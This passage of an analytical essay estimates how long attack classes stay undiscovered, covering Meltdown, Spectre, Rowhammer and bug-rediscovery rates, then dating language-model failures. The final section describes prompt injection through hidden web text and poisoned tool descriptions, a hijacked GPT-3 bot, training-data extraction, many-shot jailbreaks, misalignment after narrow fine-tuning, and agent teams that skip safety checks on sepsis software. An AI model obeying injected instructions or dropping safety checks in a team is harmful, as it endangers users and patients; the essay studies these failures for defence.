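chance of two or more = 1 − e^(−0.025) × (1 + 0.025) = 0.0003
```

At one discovery every twenty years, the probability of such a cluster is 3 in 10,000. The twenty-year figure is a guess based on a single long wait, and the true rate could have been higher. But at one discovery every seven years, the probability would still be only about 2 in 1,000, and the flaw would have had less than a 5% chance of staying hidden as long as it did. For the cluster to have an even chance, discoveries would have to come more than three times a year.

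A fairer objection is that Meltdown is in this calculation because of the cluster. With 18 classes to choose from, one may show a cluster by luck. If each class were discovered on average once every 10.5 years, the corrected average from the pooled sample, the chance that at least one of the 18 would show a cluster like this is about 2%, which is higher than 3 in 10,000 but still small. This estimate also depends on a cluster being visible in every case, but publication usually ends the period in which anyone can make an independent discovery. Intel and the others kept Meltdown secret for six months, which left time for people to find it again.

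So either the rate had risen by 2017 or the teams were not independent.

### Who had clues

The two later discoveries of Meltdown were clearly not independent of earlier work on the same idea. Prescher started from Fogh's post. According to techpartner.news' *Meet the researcher who hacked his own computer and discovered Meltdown flaw*, Fogh's blog also partly inspired the other finders, except Horn.

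The Graz group had even more clues. Fogh had pitched the idea to them in person. Gruss (2017) had posted their KAISER patch to the Linux kernel mailing list on 4 May as a defence against the lesser leak, with copies to Fogh and to an Intel address. Over the following months, the group noticed large companies working surprisingly hard to get the patch into Linux, and on 27 October Intel asked them to sign it off. Schwarz told the Taipei Times that he and his colleagues could see only one explanation, which was that the companies were secretly trying to fix a much bigger attack. Horn's report had prompted the repair work, so his discovery helped lead the group to theirs, although nobody had told them what he had found. Gruss told Davies, "We were several teams, and we had clues where to start."

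These clues explain most of the cluster in Meltdown discoveries, but not why the work began when it did. Fogh connected speculation with kernel memory around the turn of the year, Kocher and Hamburg started in early 2017, and Horn started in late April. All three starts came before Fogh's post and before Intel knew of any problem, and Fogh stresses that Horn had no access to his work before reporting. If such starts came at a constant rate, three independent ones within about six months, after two decades with none on record, would be as improbable as three independent discoveries. The count is rough, because it mixes a first idea with the start of serious work and relies on Gruss for Kocher's date, but it suggests that the chance of discovery really had gone up.

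### A blind spot on the map

Fogh's explanation is that the bug was "ripe". He compares processor research to mapping an unknown country. Researchers start from what others have published and add what they find, so the edge of the map looks much the same to all of them, and they head for the same gaps. Meltdown was a gap that published work had surrounded on all sides:

- From about 2005, Percival and others showed how to read secrets from cache timings. Yarom and Falkner later made the method much more precise.
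- In 2013 Hund, Willems and Holz noticed that a processor does a large part of a forbidden read before it reports the error. An attacker could use this to learn the layout of the kernel's memory, but not its contents.
- In 2016 two groups, one of them including Gruss and Fogh, confirmed that processors did more of this work than they needed to.
- Also in 2016, Evtyushkin and colleagues showed that branch prediction leaks information, and Wilhelm extended their attack to the software that runs virtual machines.

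Anyone can draw up such a list after a discovery, and Fogh admits that other people would pick other papers. But part of his list was already in his July 2017 post, which cited the prefetch paper and Evtyushkin's. Horn used Evtyushkin's work as a starting point and credits Wilhelm with the basic idea behind one form of Spectre. Fogh and Horn were drawing on much of the same earlier research before either could have known what the other would find.

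More people were also looking for flaws in processors. In the interview *A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years to Discover Fundamental Chip Flaw* (2018), Fogh recalls that software around 2000 had so many vulnerabilities that nobody had much reason to study a processor, which is a black box. As software became harder to break, researchers moved to hardware.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that several people making the same discovery independently is the normal pattern in science, because a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough people are paying attention to the problem. Many discoveries seem to have one author only because the others gave up when they saw the result in print. Fogh, for example, continued his research after the July post and planned an academic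 paper, but dropped it when the others published.

If Merton and Fogh are right, how long an attack class has already stayed hidden is a poor guide to how much longer it will. For most of the 21 years before 2017, key parts of the knowledge needed to find the class were missing, and few people were looking. The chance of discovery was probably far below average in those years and far above average in 2017.

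### How often two people find the same bug

Single bugs give a baseline for how common near-simultaneous discovery is. The US government cares about this figure because it keeps some vulnerabilities secret for its own use, and the risk of doing so depends on whether others will find them.

| Study | What counts as a rediscovery | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon | Someone else finds and discloses a privately held vulnerability within 90 days | 0.87% |
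| Ablon | The same, within a year | 5.76% |
| Herr and colleagues | Two different parties report the same serious flaw in Chrome | 195 of 1,798 (10.8%) |
| Herr and colleagues | The same, in Android | 77 of 352 (21.9%) |

The RAND figures come from the private collection of exploits that Ablon studied. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports an overall duplicate rate of 12.7% from the records of four open-source projects. The rate for Firefox was 14%, while OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws.

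The gap is partly because the studies compare different searchers. A private group that wants exploits may look for different flaws than people who report bugs for a reward, and Ablon notes that manual analysis often finds different flaws than automatic testing does. People who report bugs in Chrome or Android tend to seek the same rewards, often with similar tools.

The studies also measured rediscovery over different periods. Herr and colleagues could observe a second discovery only between the first report and the public fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. They found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This resembles the clustering in the Meltdown case, but part of it must come from the observation period ending when a fix appears. RAND's result also depends on the interval, and over all 14 years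 of its data the overlap was 40%. If its vulnerabilities had a constant chance of becoming public, their average life of 6.9 years would imply about 13% a year, more than twice the published 5.76%. The two studies' findings may therefore be closer than their headline figures suggest.

Herr and colleagues first published a higher estimate, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15 to 20% within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017) then acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the Chrome duplicates were not rediscoveries, because Google's automatic testing system had filed them or one person had reported the same flaw more than once. The revised study counts a flaw as rediscovered if both Google's system and an outsider found it, but not if the system found it twice.

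AI tools make this distinction harder to draw. If two people run the same model on the same code and report the same flaw in the same week, they are separate parties who ran largely the same search. A rise in duplicate reports would then show that many people use similar tools, and would be poor evidence that a flaw is easy to find by other means. An attacker with access to the same model could still find the flaw the same way.

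Meltdown is unusual even compared with Android flaws. About one in five serious Android flaws had a second finder, whereas Meltdown had two more finders within six months. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is a closer match, because Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other after it had been in the code for years.

### Signs that a class is about to be found

Before Meltdown, Fogh and the Graz researchers had already made some of the same smaller discoveries independently: Rowhammer in web browsers, a cache attack, a leak through memory chips and the prefetch trick. When separate groups keep overlapping like this, they have probably reached the limit of what is known in the same area, and several of them are likely to make a larger discovery nearby too.

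Another sign is a series of partial attacks that people explain away one at a time. *The Story of Meltdown and Spectre* (Horn and Gruss, 2018) lists the excuses. When attacks through the hardware broke encryption, people blamed the software. When such attacks revealed the kernel's location, people said the protection that hides it was "broken anyway". They blamed Rowhammer on cheap memory. Horn and Gruss add that Intel's manual had described the behaviour all along.

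A failed experiment is worth re-examining if part of it worked. Fogh's negative result contained most of what Meltdown needed. Prescher took it seriously and had a working attack four months after Fogh's post.

The last sign, which comes late, is that suppliers put far more effort into a defence than the known threat seems to justify. They may already know of a worse threat. The Graz group drew that conclusion from the rush to adopt KAISER, and others can do the same, so a secret repair may give defenders only a few months.

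Nobody has counted how often these signs appear without a new attack class following. Until someone does, they are a better reason to start searching an area than a basis for predicting when a new class will be discovered.

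## Counting the variants found after a class is disclosed

The discovery lag of an attack class ends when the class is disclosed, but some of its variants may still be unknown. Researchers are still finding variants of Spectre. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they disclosed another, Branch Target Reuse, in September 2026. It targets the compilers that browsers and other software use to produce machine code while a program runs. Spectre had by then been public for 8 years 9 months, longer than the median discovery lag of 8.0 years in the pooled sample.

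### Trying the combinations nobody had tried

Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, looked for new variants of Spectre and Meltdown by tabulating possible attacks and testing the empty cells. They sorted Spectre attacks by which of the processor's predictors the attacker misleads, and how. The attacker can train a predictor from inside the victim's process (its running program) or from another process. Because the predictor uses only some of the address bits, the training in either case can use the victim's branch address or a different address that matches it in those bits.

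On Intel processors, the results were as follows. "Known" means that someone had already published the attack.

| Where the training happens | Direction of a branch | Target of a branch | Return address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's process, same address | known | new | known |
| Victim's process, look-alike address | new | known | known |
| Another process, same address | new | known | known |
| Another process, look-alike address | new | known | known |

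All four untried combinations worked, but some combinations were not demonstrated on other manufacturers' processors. The researchers could not use a look-alike address to mislead the target predictor on AMD or ARM processors, possibly because they had not worked out which address bits those processors use.

The new entries in the first column matter because earlier attacks on that predictor had to run the victim's own branch many times. With a look-alike branch, an attacker can train the predictor elsewhere and attack a program that runs only once.

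Canella and colleagues sorted Meltdown attacks by the kind of fault the processor raises and the permission it fails to enforce. This led them to two more, one of which worked on AMD processors, where Lipp and colleagues had been unable to make the original Meltdown attack work.

The method found six attacks within eleven months of the disclosure, but it can find only combinations of entries already in the tables. The tables covered secrets in the cache, main memory and registers. In May 2019 several groups published attacks that read secrets from small buffers inside the processor, which the tables did not include.

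### Any predictor with any leak

Randal explains why new variants keep appearing. A Spectre attack needs a way to start the wrong speculation and a side channel that carries the secret out. Potentially any predictor can start the speculation, and any part of the processor whose state depends on the discarded work can serve as the side channel.

Randal lists seven ways to start the speculation and thirteen channels, including several caches, the timing of arithmetic and the processor's performance counters. If every pair worked, there would be 91 combinations, and an eighth way to start would add thirteen more. Some pairs may be impossible and nobody has tried them all, but a short list of mechanisms can produce a much longer list of variants.

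Many defences failed because they covered only some of the variants. Some early designs hid or reversed changes to the cache but left the other channels open. The only approach Randal found that stops every variant is to give up speculation altogether.

Suppliers instead protected one predictor at a time. In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan trace the resulting series of fixes and attacks for branch targets and return addresses, and add their own attack. The table also includes VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich used to steal a server's data from inside a single virtual machine (Root, 2025).

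| Attack | Year | Defence that failed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre-RSB | 2018 | Retpoline, which replaces risky jumps with returns |
| Branch History Injection | 2022 | Hardware that separates the kernel's predictions from other programs' |
| Retbleed | 2022 | Retpoline, by a different route |
| Inception | 2023 | AMD's repair for Retbleed |
| Training Solo | 2025 | Clearing or isolating the record of recent branches on entry to the kernel |
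| Branch Privilege Injection | 2025 | Intel's hardware separation, because the predictor updates late |
| VMScape | 2025 | Separation between a virtual machine and its host |
| TONTOU | 2026 | Clearing or isolating predictions before the kernel uses them |

The table contains only defences that failed, partly because researchers have little reason to name and publish a variant that existing defences already stop. The table therefore can't show how often defences work.

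TONTOU exploits the short gap between clearing a predictor and using it. The attacker times an interrupt to fall in that gap, and the kernel's interrupt-handling code then puts misleading predictions back. Designers had assumed that interrupts only added noise. On an older AMD processor, Trujillo and Yan read kernel memory at about five bytes per second, and they found the file that holds the administrator's scrambled password in five of ten attempts.

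### Rowhammer after the first defences

Memory makers responded to Rowhammer by building a defence into DDR4 chips, the generation after the one in which the problem appeared. The chip tracks rows that a program activates often and refreshes their neighbours, but it can track only a few rows at once. TRRespass (2020) hammered more rows than the chip could track, so it missed some. Blacksmith (2021) activated the rows next to the victim row more often than the decoy rows, which flipped far more bits and worked on more chips.

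Half-Double (2021) used a chip's defence, which refreshes the neighbours of a hammered row, as part of the attack. Refreshing a row also activates it, so these refreshes helped to disturb the rows one step further away.

RowPress (2023) changed how the mechanism was understood. It keeps a row open longer each time, so it needs far fewer activations to flip bits. In 2014, a test program by Kim and colleagues had left a row open without flipping any bits, which made open rows look harmless. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) treats RowHammer and RowPress as two phenomena, so RowPress could reasonably count as a separate class.

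Rowhammer attacks continued on DDR5, the next generation of memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) notes that the ZenHammer attack already worked on some DDR5 memory. Another attack, Phoenix, followed. *GPUHammer* also extended Rowhammer to the memory of graphics processors, which nobody had tested because no open tools existed for it.

NVIDIA recommended that users of its graphics processors turn on error correction, which repairs one wrong bit in each small block of data and detects two. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, flipped enough bits to defeat it. Two flips in one block crashed the processor about once an hour. The processor also took about ten milliseconds to stop after detecting such an error, which was long enough for an attacker to use the corrupted data and take control of the system. NVIDIA's advice was sound against the attacks known when it was given, because they produced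 too few flips for two to land in one block.

### Why format strings stopped producing surprises

After the wu-ftpd exploit of June 2000, people reported format string vulnerabilities in many other programs, but almost all the reports described the same mistake. It is visible in the source code, so tools such as DeKok's scanner can look for it, and compilers began to warn programmers when a format string was not fixed text. MITRE, which maintains the CVE register, counted vulnerabilities by type for 2001 to 2006 and found that the share involving format strings fell.

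Compiler warnings probably contributed to the fall in share, although the share would also have fallen if people had reported more flaws of other types. No similar warning can eliminate Spectre, because the program under attack need not contain a mistake. Padding oracles are an intermediate case, because the rule for avoiding them was clear but developers kept introducing new differences that an attacker could observe.

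### Estimating the chance of a new kind

How many reports there are says little about how much of a class remains unknown. A better question is how often a report reveals a kind of attack that nobody had seen before, which we can estimate as follows:

1. Write down what makes two attacks different kinds before counting any.
2. List every find in order of publication, including further examples of known kinds.
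3. Plot the number of distinct kinds against the number of finds. If the curve flattens, new finds are mostly repeating old kinds.
4. Divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of finds. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find will be of a new kind.

The statistician I. J. Good published the rule in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It works because a find would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if its kind appears once in the full list. The share of finds that meet this condition is therefore the share that would have been new.

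We can count variants using the examples in Randal's list of Spectre attacks. A "kind" here means a way of starting the wrong speculation, and an attack that Randal lists under two kinds counts once under each.

| What starts the speculation | 2018 | 2019 to 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted direction of a branch | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Predicted target of a branch | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Predicted return address | 2 | 3 | 5 |
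| Record of recent branches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted order of memory accesses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| String comparison | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Division | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **14** | **24** |

Four kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is:

```
chance that the next find is of a new kind = 4 / 24 = 17%
```

With so few finds, the true chance could easily be half or twice that. The estimate also depends on what counts as a find. Canella and colleagues don't treat an attack as a separate variant if it only applies a known one in a new setting, such as over a network. Leaving out the four entries of that type raises the estimate to 4 in 20, or 20%.

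We can also test the rule on past finds. At the end of 2018, only one of the ten finds was the sole example of its kind, so the rule gave a 10% chance that the next find would be a new kind. Three of the next 14 finds (21%) were new kinds. If the chance had been 10% each time, three or more would have turned up about one time in six, so the rule did not clearly fail. But two of the three, string comparison and division, came from the same team, which used random testing. The rule assumes that people keep searching as they did before, and a new method can find kinds that the old ones missed.

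How researchers search and publish can distort the estimate in either direction. They are more likely to publish something new than a repeat, which makes the estimate too high. But de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues point out in *Phantom Trails* that automated tools often search with templates of known flaws. Such tools mostly find similar flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

Suppliers and researchers may also disagree about what is new. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) relates that attack to two older ones and offers no additional guidance, while Trujillo and Yan call it a new class and note that Intel's guidance does not mention interrupts. Researchers using the testing tool TREVEX reported another attack to AMD as new, but AMD placed it under an entry from 2021. Suppliers may prefer the older label because it implies that their existing advice is enough, while researchers gain more credit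 for a new class, so it makes sense to settle the definition before counting.

Some attacks should not count as new kinds under any sensible definition. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes an attack that got past an Intel barrier meant to erase old predictions. The barrier kept some of them because of an error in the processor's built-in code, so the attack is an instance of a known kind that exploits a flaw in one repair.

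### More searching or more to find

A rising count of variants can mean that the number of possible attacks is growing, or only that more people are looking. Results for graphics memory show how misleading a count can be. On the same model of NVIDIA card, *GPUHammer* flipped 16 bits per gigabyte in 2025, an attack called GDDRHammer flipped 758, and Lin and colleagues flipped 114,488. This roughly 7,000-fold increase in about a year came from better knowledge of the hardware, not from worse memory. Lin and colleagues had worked out that the card was merging many of the repeated reads, and that the memory's defence acted only about once in every 72 refresh intervals. Some earlier attackers had assumed it acted in every one.

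Running the same test on old and new products can separate the two explanations. If the new products fail more often, there is more to find. This is the case with Rowhammer, since newer chips flip bits after far fewer activations than the modules that Kim and colleagues measured in 2014. If old products that passed earlier tests fail a new one, the weakness was already there and researchers have become better at finding it.

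The start-date rule helps too. The six attacks that Canella and colleagues added worked on processors already in use, so people were exposed to them before anyone described them. TRRespass and TONTOU could not have existed before the defences they defeat, so in those cases the repairs gave attackers something new to find. Wider use of a design can also increase the number of vulnerable products without adding new kinds of attack. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated all the major Spectre variants, none of them new, on processors built to RISC-V, a newer chip standard.

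When nobody can repeat the tests, it helps to divide the number of new variants by the effort spent finding them, measured in papers or hours of automated testing. If 20 papers report four new variants in one year and 60 papers report six the next, the count has risen by half, but the yield has fallen from one new variant per five papers to one per ten. That would suggest that researchers are running out of variants their methods can find.

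## Dating the failure classes of deployed language models

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The record for large language models begins on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a small version of it. None of these models' failure classes can yet have a lag of 8.0 years, the median for the 18 attack classes, because the models have not been in use that long.

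Some failures of language models involve no attacker, so the dating rules need one change. For these failures, the first public demonstration on a model in use replaces the first working attack. The coding sentence states which ordinary input or training step triggers the failure, what the model does wrong and what people had expected instead.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, as in SQL injection, a program mixes a stranger's text with its own instructions. A developer writes an instruction, such as "Translate the following text", and the program adds the stranger's text after it. The model receives both as a single text with no reliable boundary between them, so it may follow instructions in the stranger's part.

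The enabling feature arrived on 11 June 2020, when OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta of an interface that takes in text and returns text. Reddit and Quizlet were among the first companies to join. The start-date rule also requires a protection that people relied on, which in this case was OpenAI's review of applications before they went live. OpenAI considered applications with a narrow purpose less open to misuse than those that would write anything, but an injected instruction can turn a narrow application into an open-ended one.

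A stranger could probably have diverted the GPT-3 models of 2020 by writing a fake answer followed by a new task, because those models continued whatever pattern their input set. This date is open to dispute because the models had no special training in following instructions. OpenAI made models with that training its default only in January 2022, and counting from then would cut the lag to under eight months. Testing one of the 2020 models would show whether the attack worked on it.

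Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gave the attack its name on 12 September 2022, but others had described it earlier:

- On 3 May 2022 the security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI, which confirmed receipt within half an hour. The evidence is an email in Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), which the company made public on 22 September.
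- On 13 May a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection. The idea was to make the model think it had finished its task, then ask it to repeat its original instruction. Willison later credited this user with coining the term four months before he did.
- On 11 or 12 September Riley Goodside posted working examples. Willison's post of 12 September says "yesterday", but the copy of the tweet in the AI Incident Database carries the date 12 September. Time zones may explain the difference.
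- On 15 September Twitter users took over a recruitment startup's bot, which used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. According to Willison, one of them got it to reveal its instructions and another got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

The tweet of 13 May is the first hint, because it describes what the outsider writes and how the model mishandles it. Goodside ran his examples on prompts he had written himself, so the first working attack on a system in ordinary use is the takeover of the bot.

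In *5 Years of Defending AI*, Preamble claims the "foundational discovery" and credits Willison only with the name. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but its email predates every public text on the list. The coding rule records private knowledge separately. Using the email as the end date would shorten the lag from 2.3 years to 1.9, so the dispute affects the credit more than the measurement.

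General recognition depends on a second independent group. Willison's post links to a "very recent" paper in which Preamble's researchers tested several models. The second group was Perez and Ribeiro, who released a framework for composing test attacks with *Ignore Previous Prompt* in November 2022.

Four days after prompt injection was recognized, the programmer Simon Willison admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not this attack. One GPT-3 model already took instructions and input separately, as parameterized queries do to prevent SQL injection, but injected text still worked on it. By April 2023, Willison thought that truly separating instructions from input would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the then-current design of language models.

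Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can give a model instructions without talking to it. They put instructions in web pages as text invisible to human visitors, and Microsoft's Bing Chat followed them when it read the page for a user. Emails and shared computer code can carry such instructions too. Greshake and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2023, the month Microsoft launched Bing Chat. The mechanism is the same as before, so this is a variant and gets no row of its own.

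Poisoned tool descriptions are harder to date. AI assistants can load tools from outside suppliers, and the model reads a description of each tool to learn when to use it. A malicious supplier can hide instructions in that description. Anthropic released a widely used standard for connecting such tools in November 2024, and the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in April 2025, a lag of about four months. However, ChatGPT had been reading plugin descriptions written by outside developers since March 2023, so the true lag may be two years.

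### Extraction of training data

A model trained to predict the next token can reduce its errors by memorising some of its training texts. Someone who can query the model may then get it to reproduce them, including private details that the developer never meant to publish.

The first hint came a year before GPT-2, when Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. When they typed the beginning of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. They also recovered credit card numbers from a model trained on Enron emails. The paper meets the coding rule because it describes what the outsider types and how the model reveals the secret.

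*The Secret Sharer* had already found memorisation in models that did not overfit, meaning that they did not predict their training texts much better than new ones. Many people nevertheless assumed that large models were safe, because they associated leaks with overfitting and GPT-2 barely overfitted. In December 2020, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) explained why this was wrong. GPT-2 did only slightly better on its training texts on average, but it had still memorised particular ones.

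To find memorised training data, researchers had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and picked out samples to which it assigned a surprisingly high probability, for example compared with another model. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were copied word for word from the training data. One gave a person's name, address, phone number and fax number. The researchers also found a memorised text among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3, where anyone could have spotted it.

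Both the start and end dates of this lag are open to dispute. The attack used the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in November 2019, and counting from then gives 1.1 years instead of 1.8. The end date is disputable because GPT-2 was a research release trained on public web pages. *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, by members of the same research group, points out that none of their earlier attacks had worked on an actual product. If only a commercial product counts, the lag runs to November 2023 and is 4.8 years. The 2020 attack is the better end date because people were using GPT-2 and expected it not to copy its training data.

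The attack on ChatGPT shows how a failure can go unnoticed in a public model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first tried the method that had worked on older models, and only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output consisted of long passages copied from its training data. ChatGPT's training as a chat assistant hid what it had memorised. The researchers then asked it to repeat a single word endlessly. After a few hundred repetitions it began producing other text, some of it copied. They collected more than 10,000 distinct copied passages for $200.

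Nasr had noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper. The team recognised the output as copied text on 31 July, when they matched it to a public dataset. In early August several other people noticed the same behaviour but didn't recognise the copied text, much as Miller's team had explained the C shell's crash without seeing an attack in it. The team estimated that people had spent more than a billion hours using ChatGPT by then. Even the best tests available would have missed the problem.

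The team also tried the Good–Turing method, used above to estimate the chance of a new Spectre variant. It gave an estimate of at least 1.5 million memorised sequences in ChatGPT, but the team advised against trusting the figure. On an open model, where they could collect far more output, the method's estimates were too low until they had about 500 million examples. Estimates based on a few dozen attacks need at least as much caution.

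General recognition came by March 2023, when OpenAI reported that it had trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests, including extraction attempts. Someone applying the rule strictly might choose a later date, because the rule requires an independent group and two of the twelve people who wrote the 2020 paper worked at OpenAI.

### Long inputs and encrypted replies

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Models pick up patterns from examples in their input, so an attacker can fill a long input with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers described this in April 2024 and found that it worked better the more examples they included. The attack requires a model that accepts very long inputs, which Anthropic's own model Claude had done since May 2023.

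The first hint of this attack class is *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (October 2023), which used only a handful of examples. If the sentence used to code the class doesn't mention length, that paper becomes the first working attack, and the start date moves back to November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The lag is 0.9 years with or without the mention of length.

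Attackers need no access to the model for the next class. Chat services send a reply in pieces as the model produces it, and encryption hides the content of each piece but not its size or timing. In March 2024 Weiss and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper could work out the length of each token from packet sizes and use the lengths to guess the text. *Whisper Leak* (2025) used the pattern of sizes and timings to identify the topic of the user's question, even when a provider sent several tokens together.

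This attack could count as a variant of a much older class, because researchers had long used packet sizes and timings to identify the websites people visit over encrypted connections. Published warnings were available to the designers of chat services before they built anything, as they were to NIST's reviewers in the case of cache timing.

### Failures without an attacker

The fault with the longest lag in the table looks harmless. Developers build a model's vocabulary of tokens from a sample of text before training it. If a string is common in that sample but rare in the training text, the string gets its own token, but the model hardly learns what the token means. In February 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some models, when asked to repeat such tokens (one was a Reddit username), evaded the request, insulted the user or said a different word.

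GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared this vocabulary, so the fault dates from February 2019 and the lag is four years, or 2.7 years if counted from the GPT-3 interface of June 2020. Anyone could have triggered the failure by typing the right string, but hardly anyone had a reason to. In May 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo of Cohere published an automatic search for such tokens in many models, so the failure was generally recognized by then at the latest.

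Two classes from 2025 concern fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. In February, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers found a weaker effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers had been able to fine-tune since August 2023.

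A possible earlier hint dates from October 2023, when Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples could make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests. A reader could have concluded that fine-tuning weakens safety training, but not that training on bad code would make a model hostile in general, so the paper fails the coding rule. By June 2025 OpenAI had published a way to detect and reverse this general hostility, which counts as general recognition.

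In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it. They made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists, also came to prefer owls. This generally happened only when both models had started out as the same model, so the numbers must carry some trace of the first model that only a closely related model picks up. Customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo from August 2023, but developers were training models on the output of other models well before then, so the design that makes this possible dates from August 2023 at the latest.

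### Teams of agents, a class from 2026

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, and developers increasingly divide large tasks among several agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (April 2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. They used ten consulting projects and two programming projects, and in each one, a business goal conflicted with safety or ethics.

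With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, partly because they refused more often. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. But the gap was still 2.3 points after the researchers removed all refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found a gap.

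In November, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that was fatal if missed. The agents had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but could not do both. With the three models that had the largest gaps, the teams' software caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's.

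Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to fix it if they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

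The evidence for this explanation is uneven. In a second task, building a news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The behaviour labels also came from a model that read the transcripts. All five models were from Anthropic, although the April study included two from OpenAI.

The start date is uncertain because the gap depends on the model. On the sepsis task, the gap was only about five points for Opus 4.1 and far larger for more capable models, much as bit flips were more common in newer memory chips. On the news task, however, the most capable model had the smallest gap. Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap on the consulting projects, so the failure class was possible by August 2025, when Anthropic released it. Counting from that date gives a lag of 0.7 years. But developers had been building teams of agents since 2023, and if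 the models of that time already behaved this way, the lag is 2.8 years.

Earlier studies had reported that agents in teams coordinate badly and fail to check each other's work. These studies presented the problem as a loss of capability, just as memory makers had treated Rowhammer as a reliability problem. Psychologists had described the human version in 1968, when they found that bystanders are slower to help in an emergency if others are present. Neither line of work describes a team of models dropping safety rules that each model keeps when working alone, so neither counts as a first hint.

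General recognition has no date yet. All four people who wrote the November study also worked on the April study, so they do not count as a second independent group.

### The median and its ceiling

The table gives each lag in years, with the same signs as the table of security classes.

| Failure class | Enabling feature | Start date | First hint | First working attack or demonstration | General recognition |
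|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions and outside text share one input | June 2020 | May 2022: 1.9 | September 2022: 2.3 | November 2022: 2.4 |
| Extraction of training data | Open access to models trained on collected text | February 2019 | February 2018: before the start date | December 2020: 1.8 | March 2023: ≤4.1 |
| Jailbreaks through long inputs | Room for very long inputs | May 2023 | October 2023: 0.4 | April 2024: 0.9 | not dated |
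| Leaks from encrypted replies | Sending replies in pieces | November 2022 | March 2024: 1.3 | March 2024: 1.3 | November 2025: ≤2.9 |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | Models read outside suppliers' descriptions | November 2024 or earlier | April 2025: ≥0.3 | April 2025: ≥0.3 | not dated |
| Tokens that trigger erratic output | Vocabulary and model built from different text | February 2019 | February 2023: 4.0 | February 2023: 4.0 | May 2024: ≤5.2 |
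| Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning | Fine-tuning of chat models | August 2023 | February 2025: 1.5 | February 2025: 1.5 | June 2025: 1.8 |
| Traits passed on through unrelated data | Training on another model's output | August 2023 or earlier | July 2025: ≥1.9 | July 2025: ≥1.9 | not dated |
| Agents in teams checking less | Dividing a task among agents | August 2025 or earlier | April 2026: ≥0.7 | April 2026: ≥0.7 | none yet |
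| **Median** | | | **1.3** | **1.5** | **2.9 (five classes)** |

The median lag to a first demonstration is 1.5 years, compared with 8.0 years for the security classes. Without the two rows that could count as variants (tool descriptions and encrypted replies), the median is 1.8 years.

Most of the difference between 1.5 and 8.0 could come from right truncation. By December 2026, the nine classes had been possible for only 1.3 to 7.8 years. If true lags follow an exponential distribution, we can calculate the median that nine classes with these start dates should show:

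| True mean lag | Expected median of the nine known lags |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.0 years |
| 5 years | 1.3 years |
| 10.5 years | 1.5 years |
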